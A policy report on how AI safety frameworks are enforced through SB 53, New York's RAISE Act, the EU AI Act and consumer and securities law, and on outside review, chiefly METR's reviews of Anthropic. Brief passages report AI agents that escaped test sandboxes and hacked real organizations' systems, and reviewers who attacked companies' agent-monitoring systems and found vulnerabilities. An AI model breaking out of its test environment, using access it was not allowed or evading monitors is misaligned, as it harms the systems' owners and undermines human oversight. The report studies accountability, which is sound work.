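A hospital that can't get a safety clause into its contract may still benefit if a public authority can act on the vendor's public statements. Some recent laws require AI companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Older laws against deception can also apply to voluntary statements, if they are specific enough to be false.

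### Laws that require a framework

The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the safety chapter of the code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. The US columns use the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026.

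| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
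| What they must follow | Their own framework | Their own framework | The act's duties, which signatories can meet through the code |
| Misleading statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The same | Fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
| Who enforces | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office writing the rules | The European Commission |
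| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 for the duties; August 2, 2026 for the Commission's powers |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Because of the words "comply with", the state can seek a penalty if the company ignores its own framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. For example, a company could write that it hires outside testers when its executives consider them useful, and it would comply without hiring any if the executives never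 did.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent", although catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. That understates the duty to comply, but the law does not require independent checks of compliance. Political limits partly explain the design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

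A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

SB 53 covers only "catastrophic" risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore doesn't cover a medical chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose, even if the vendor tested it poorly.

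New York's law was originally stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

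New York still goes further in a few ways. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The new office within the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements. The developer must also file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts before it operates a frontier model in the state. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The EU code has more substantive requirements. Signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). They must also maintain safeguards for a model's entire lifecycle, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the code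 and secondarily on SB 53.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the act's duties and show the Commission how. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. Buyers could therefore learn less from the EU system than from California's, even though the EU asks companies for more.

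### Incident reports and employees

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, and the EU code's deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the harm. California and New York both require companies to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

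The two US state laws define an incident narrowly. If thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither law would normally require a report, whereas the EU code gives signatories five days to report such a theft. OpenAI may not have had to report its models' July hack of Hugging Face under SB 53, because the hack apparently caused no injuries and nothing near $1 billion in damage. A report might have been required if the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

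Customers won't see the individual reports, which both states exempt from their public records laws. California will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

Employees may be a better source of evidence of a breach than customers reading a redacted framework. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report violations to the attorney general. An engineer in such a role who knows that the company skipped a required test can therefore tell the attorney general, who has the power to sue. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

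### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

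| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research |
| "Catastrophic risk" | The laws' definitions | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| Main contents | Capability tiers, safeguards, protection of weights, incident response | Company plans, industry recommendations, risk reports, a roadmap, conditional duties to delay |
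| Consequence of a breach | A civil penalty under SB 53 | Internal investigation and correction |

There are ordinary reasons to keep the two apart. The laws define catastrophic risk by casualty counts and dollar amounts, while Anthropic's own policy uses the term more loosely. Anthropic also wants to keep that policy focused on its most central measures. The February rewrite also removed references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks, as Williams and Freund note, but SB 53 covers all of these.

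Keeping a separate document also limits Anthropic's legal exposure. SB 53 penalizes a company for not complying with its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would keep uncertain plans out of that framework. With two documents, Anthropic can announce ambitious plans in its Responsible Scaling Policy and limit the SB 53 framework to promises it expects to keep. The drawback for customers is that the Responsible Scaling Policy is better known but isn't the document Anthropic offers for enforcement. For example, publishing a risk report late would break the policy but would not by itself show a violation of SB 53.

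When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said companies would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". It later wrote that the law ensured companies could not abandon such commitments quietly. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic openly revised its voluntary policy to drop the general promise to pause. SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a legally required framework if Anthropic had published a justification.

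SB 53's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", arguably covers the Responsible Scaling Policy too. The attorney general could argue that Anthropic must comply with both documents. Anthropic would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has identified which one. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

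The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid because it applies wherever the company makes the statement. Missing a roadmap goal on weapons filters would not violate SB 53, but Anthropic could violate it by recording the goal as complete when the responsible staff knew it was not. Anthropic's first risk report rated the risk from its models too low, but the law would not penalize that mistake if Anthropic made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for the rating at the time.

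### The laws against deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A vendor that advertises "isolated" AI agents should therefore already have test results showing that the isolation works.

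A vendor's practice can be unfair even if the vendor made no safety promises. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

In 2020 the FTC brought a case against Zoom over a specific security claim. It alleged that Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption while keeping keys that could let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to run a security program with regular outside assessments. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first violation of Section 5. Violating an FTC order is much more expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

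State consumer-protection laws contain similar bans, and many allow penalties for a first violation. Arizona's maximum is $10,000 for each willful violation. If a court counted 50,000 misled users as 50,000 violations, the maximum would be $500 million, although courts have considerable discretion over the count and the amount.

Securities law protects investors, so a customer harmed by a company's false statement gets nothing from an investor lawsuit. If a company's offering documents contain a material false statement, people who bought the shares can generally recover their losses from the company even if the error was innocent. For statements elsewhere, such as on a website, investors must usually prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

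These laws rarely punish a company just for missing a goal. The statement "We aim to finish the work by July" is false if the company had no such aim, but missing the deadline does not by itself make it false. A statement that the company finished the work in June is much easier to disprove.

### Puffery and factual claims in court

A ruling in *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024) concerned both general and specific statements about security. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks, and hackers used one of its updates to break into its customers' systems in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US securities law, accused the company of misleading investors about its security.

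SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described specific practices, such as requiring strong passwords and limiting employees' access to what their jobs needed. The SEC alleged that internal records showed serious failures in both areas. Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the fraud claims over this statement to proceed, even though the company had written it for customers. But he dismissed claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's commitment to security in general terms, because they were too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

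The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so he did not find that SolarWinds had committed fraud. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

Marriott won a similar dispute after hackers obtained hundreds of millions of guest records. Investors sued over its statements that protecting customer data was critical to the company. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit, reasoning that a company can truthfully call data protection important without promising that its own protection is good.

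An AI vendor that says "safety is our highest priority" is likely to get the same treatment as Marriott. If the vendor says it tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons and found no significant increase in risk, a court could compare that statement with the test records. Buyers can make the same distinction by asking which internal document would prove a statement false. If they can't think of one, a regulator would probably struggle to find one too.

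### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no court or regulator appeared to have penalized a frontier AI developer for breaking its published safety framework. The main actions were still investigations or allegations.

| Action | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 accusation, February | Whether OpenAI released a model without safeguards its framework required | OpenAI denies it; no announced penalty |
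| FTC investigation | Possible consumer-protection violations by OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Demands for documents and testimony; no announced charges |
| Lawsuits by eight states, October | Alleged harm to children and deception of adults by OpenAI | Filed; no finding of liability |
| European Commission | AI agents that got out of tests and hacked other systems | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

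The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the SB 53 accusation over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

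If the case reached court, a judge would first have to interpret OpenAI's framework, as with a vague contract term. But here a company could benefit from ambiguity in a rule it wrote for itself.

The FTC opened its investigation during the summer and confirmed it on September 30, a day after the White House accord. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

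Those documents are likely to cover the companies' own incidents. Brinsa describes a test in which Anthropic told Claude in a prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The test machines were online, and Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. The prompt was not a claim to consumers, so its inaccuracy would not by itself prove deception. The FTC would need to find a misleading statement or omission that reached customers, or show that the testing was unfair. Brinsa also reports that the agency planned to ask METR for information, so outside evaluators' files could become evidence.

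State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints had large identical passages. The suits rely on consumer-protection laws (BNN Bloomberg, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids*, 2026) and also raise the danger of AI agents that hack computers (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

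The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and other protections for teenagers. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private lawsuits are pending.

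These cases concern everyday harms to users, so they may reveal little about whether a court would enforce a framework for catastrophic risks. They could still show how specific a safety claim has to be before a chatbot company is liable for it.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the largest fines for breaking an AI safety law would not apply to some of the year's most serious incidents.

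### Safety statements in Anthropic's share offering

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, some of its safety statements became statements to investors. The company said in its amended prospectus that it had reached the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Investors don't gain a right to make Anthropic follow the policy, but they may have a claim if statements in the prospectus were false or misleading.

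Part of the declaration was a judgment about future models, which is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the company did not hold the opinion, or if omitting facts about its basis made it misleading. A slowdown in Anthropic's research next year would not be enough for a claim. Evidence that its own researchers had rejected the forecast, and that it had not disclosed this, would be much stronger.

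US law protects many company predictions that come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that statutory protection. Anthropic therefore has more reason to be careful in its prospectus than in a blog post. A buyer who finds a safety claim on a vendor's website should check whether and how the vendor repeats it to investors.

### Penalties and revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day.

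| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a year's revenue at this rate | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

The EU bases its limit on fines on the previous financial year's revenue, so the limit lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, which would limit a fine imposed in 2026 to about $168 million.

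The state penalties alone are too small to deter a large company, since delaying a major model by one day could cost more than $1 million. The total could be higher because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company omitted a required test from 20 releases, the attorney general could seek up to $20 million by treating each omission as a separate violation. The company could also lose customers after a public finding, and that loss counts along with the fine in the keep-or-break inequality.

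Consumer-protection cases can involve far larger sums than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The report on the eight state suits instead mentions $942 million won from Meta with the same legal approach, which may be a narrower figure.

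### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

The threat of fines for breaking specific promises gives companies a reason to make vague ones. The rulings on puffery strengthen that incentive, because SolarWinds faced a fraud claim over how it described its passwords but not over its general praise of its security. SB 53 could have the same effect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk altogether.

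Research on financial disclosure offers some support. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress made it harder in 1995 to sue over them. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies tended to disclose less after investors sued them, even though better disclosure might have seemed safer.

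Liability can also lead companies to disclose bad news. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that companies announce poor results early partly to avoid lawsuits for hiding them. But the bad news in his sample was usually less precise than the good news. An AI company under similar pressure might disclose an incident promptly but describe it in general terms.

The evidence from AI companies is limited. Anthropic softened its voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the policy was not the framework it had designated under the law. It also began publishing dated goals and grading itself on them, which a company mainly worried about liability would probably have avoided. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith may have made this less risky.

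Lawmakers can limit vagueness by specifying what a company must disclose. Investors can compare companies' profits because accounting rules define profit, whereas SB 53 lets each developer define its own risk thresholds. The EU requires measurable thresholds and New York requires detail, which leaves less room for general language. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026).

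## What outside reviewers can verify

Buyers learn little from a safety framework, however detailed, unless someone can compare it with what the company did. Anyone can check whether the company met a deadline or published a document. The evidence for most other claims is inside the company, so a reviewer can check them only if the company grants access. The value of the reviewer's opinion then depends on who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer saw and compared it with, who controlled publication, and what happens if the opinion is unfavorable.

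### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on this point. Many factories there had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of a sample of 473 factories and worked with the regulator to change the rules for them. They described the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

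For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings. The remaining factories hired their own auditors as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

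The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The experiment is also hard to copy for AI. Particulates have a legal limit and a second engineer can remeasure them, but no one has agreed on a unit for the risk that a model will deceive its users. Gujarat's regulator received every audit and could shut a factory down. Random assignment would also make little difference if only three or four organizations were able to review a frontier model. But the incentive problem does carry over to AI, because an auditor who needs to be rehired has a reason to overlook problems. If AI companies choose and pay the auditors they must hire by December 31 under the White House accord, they will be using the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

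Anthropic has stricter rules for reviewers of its risk reports, although it still chooses them, subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic considers a team unsuitable if its revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

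METR, the nonprofit that has done most of this work, is mostly financially independent of Anthropic. It evaluated the Claude Mythos 5.1 model under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026), and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its list of updates. AI companies do give it access to their models and free tokens to use them. METR would stay solvent without Anthropic's cooperation, but its job would be much harder.

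*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. The concern is reasonable, but most people who know enough to review a frontier model come from the same small field, so a stricter rule might leave very few candidates.

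Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with the job of attacking its newest models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has a valuable relationship to protect. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying Accenture directly because neither existed yet.

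### What the reviewer can see

METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, other internal material, written answers and interviews. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation in September 2026, it provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run its own tests for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible.

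In both cases, Anthropic provided most of the evidence, and METR would have struggled to notice if something was missing. A reviewer that sends written questions learns only about what it asks, and has to assume the answers are honest.

Since October, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic with company equipment and office space. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes their access as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can therefore look for records that nobody offered them. But six people can examine only a small part of the work of a company with thousands of employees.

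The access reviewers need also depends on what they are trying to verify. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. She added that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A buyer may therefore learn little about an agent from a review of the model alone.

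### What standard the reviewer applies

Reviewers of AI safety have no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports a good score on an alignment benchmark, its training may simply have taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

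Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to address whether a risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, how Anthropic could reduce the risks and whether the redactions are justified. It sets no pass mark, so two competent reviewers could cover all of these topics and reach different conclusions.

The lack of a standard matters less when a reviewer tries to break a safeguard. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A working attack proves that a safeguard has a flaw, whatever standard one prefers, but failing to find an attack in three weeks would not prove that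 the safeguard is sound.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has loosened during 2026. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from a review that METR published in May and could veto its publication, but did neither. The companies in METR's spring pilot could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. Anthropic had more influence over the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card.

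Under the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides whether a given fact belongs in one of them.

This power mattered within weeks. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its judgment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

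Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That motive is commercial, but it can also be about safety, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might make the race between developers worse. However, the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's reading of ambiguous data. Cotra objects more broadly that nobody can develop good safety standards from opaque judgments, even honest ones.

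The same work also showed what reviewers can learn from a private version. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two, the level that matters for its AI research threshold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

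METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the estimate was.

### When Anthropic must have a review, and what follows

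Anthropic must complete a full outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that a report meets this definition. The trust can also request a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

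METR's reviews of the August report therefore went beyond what the policy required. The rule's first real test may be the next report, due by February 2027. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold but placed its newest model below that threshold, so it is unclear whether the next report would cover a highly capable model. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promises outside review of the work the threshold requires, such as security research and alignment assessments.

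Even when outside review is compulsory, it comes after the risk report has gone to the board. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report, which then goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week after that and asks for public comments within 30 days. If the board receives a report on June 1, the reviewer might not comment until July 8, and the models covered by the report could be in use throughout. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's and may require this later.

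The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to change its plans if a reviewer disagrees. Gyges's central objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which may be enough to make it correct a misleading sentence but perhaps not to make it delay a valuable model.

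The annual auditor has the narrower task of checking whether Anthropic followed its procedures, such as publishing a risk report within six months and sending it to the trust. Anthropic has not promised to publish the auditor's findings.

### One review in detail

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates what an outside reviewer can establish. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too capable for most of its tests. METR also saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

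The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 employees would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 40 percent or at zero. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called this a significant issue and recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent.

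Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, which METR (2026) listed as a significant issue in its original review. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

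| Anthropic's claim | METR's finding |
|---|---|
| The model is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Agreed, but found significant problems in the reasoning |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain, because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Agreed, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report |
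| No survey participant believed the model met the threshold | Disputed; one of the 16 never answered directly |
| Employees who changed their answers had misread the question or reconsidered | Saw no sign of strong pressure, but received only summaries of the conversations |
| AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields | Thought this likely, but did not investigate deeply and lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons |

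Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's conclusion was right but its evidence was inadequate. METR agreed with the conclusion in part because of its own test results and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. A reviewer working before the model's release would not have had the evidence from public use.

An attentive reader of the published documents could have found some of these problems, such as the small sample. Only someone with private access could have seen the missing answer and the survey form's leading title. The review took about nine weeks, from March 6 to May 8.

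### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not provide the access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, since its terms are less demanding than Altman's pledge.

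Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced an embedded team, but Google took part in METR's pilot with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, and METR wrote a private report for each company as well as a public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because METR studied the four companies at about the same time, the pilot allowed some comparison between them, which a review commissioned by one company cannot provide.

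### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

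After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions. This should include versions with the fewest safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do and not just how often it refuses.

The code covers far more models than Anthropic's compulsory review, which applies only above its AI research threshold. But the code concerns tests of a model, while METR's reviews assess a company's whole argument that the risk is acceptable. Signatories also choose the evaluators, and customers may see only a summary of the results.

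### What certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about safety with two certificates that any large software company might hold. One of them, SOC 2, is actually an accounting firm's report on a company's controls over its systems. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls as of one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months.

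An auditor preparing a SOC 2 Type II report might take 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the company closed their accounts within a day. If it closed three late, the report would normally list them as exceptions. This is useful evidence on whether unauthorized people can reach a customer's data. The report doesn't cover whether the model gives dangerous advice or deceives users, because SOC 2 has no criteria for how a model behaves.

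ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. To meet it, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, and keep improving its process. Accredited bodies certify companies against the standard, usually for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

The standard does not set a maximum level of risk for a model. Two certified companies could find on the same test that a model helps with 2 percent of dangerous requests, make opposite decisions about releasing it, and both keep their certificates if they followed their own processes and documented the decision. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products or offices, which its scope statement should list. Both documents are in effect audits of procedure, and a vendor can hold both while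 selling a model that no outsider has tested for severe risks.

### Four kinds of check compared

The table applies the eight questions to a goal in Anthropic's roadmap, the yearly procedural review in its policy, an outside review of a risk report under the same policy, and a European Commission inspection under the AI Act. A regulator has the most power, but it may know less about the technology than the company does. METR already gives the EU's AI Office technical assistance.

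| Question | Self-graded goal | Procedural audit | Substantive outside review | Regulator's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes what? | The company reports on its own progress | The company commissions a check of whether it followed its procedures | The company gives access, and the reviewer gives an opinion on the risks | The company supplies information and access |
| To whom? | The public | Mainly the company itself | The public, with redactions | The regulator |
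| On what trigger? | The company's target date | The calendar | A highly capable model and heavy redactions, a request by the trust, or the company's choice | The regulator's decision, within the law |
| By when? | A date the company can move | About once a year | Within 30 days of receiving the report, if the reviewer agrees | A deadline the regulator sets |
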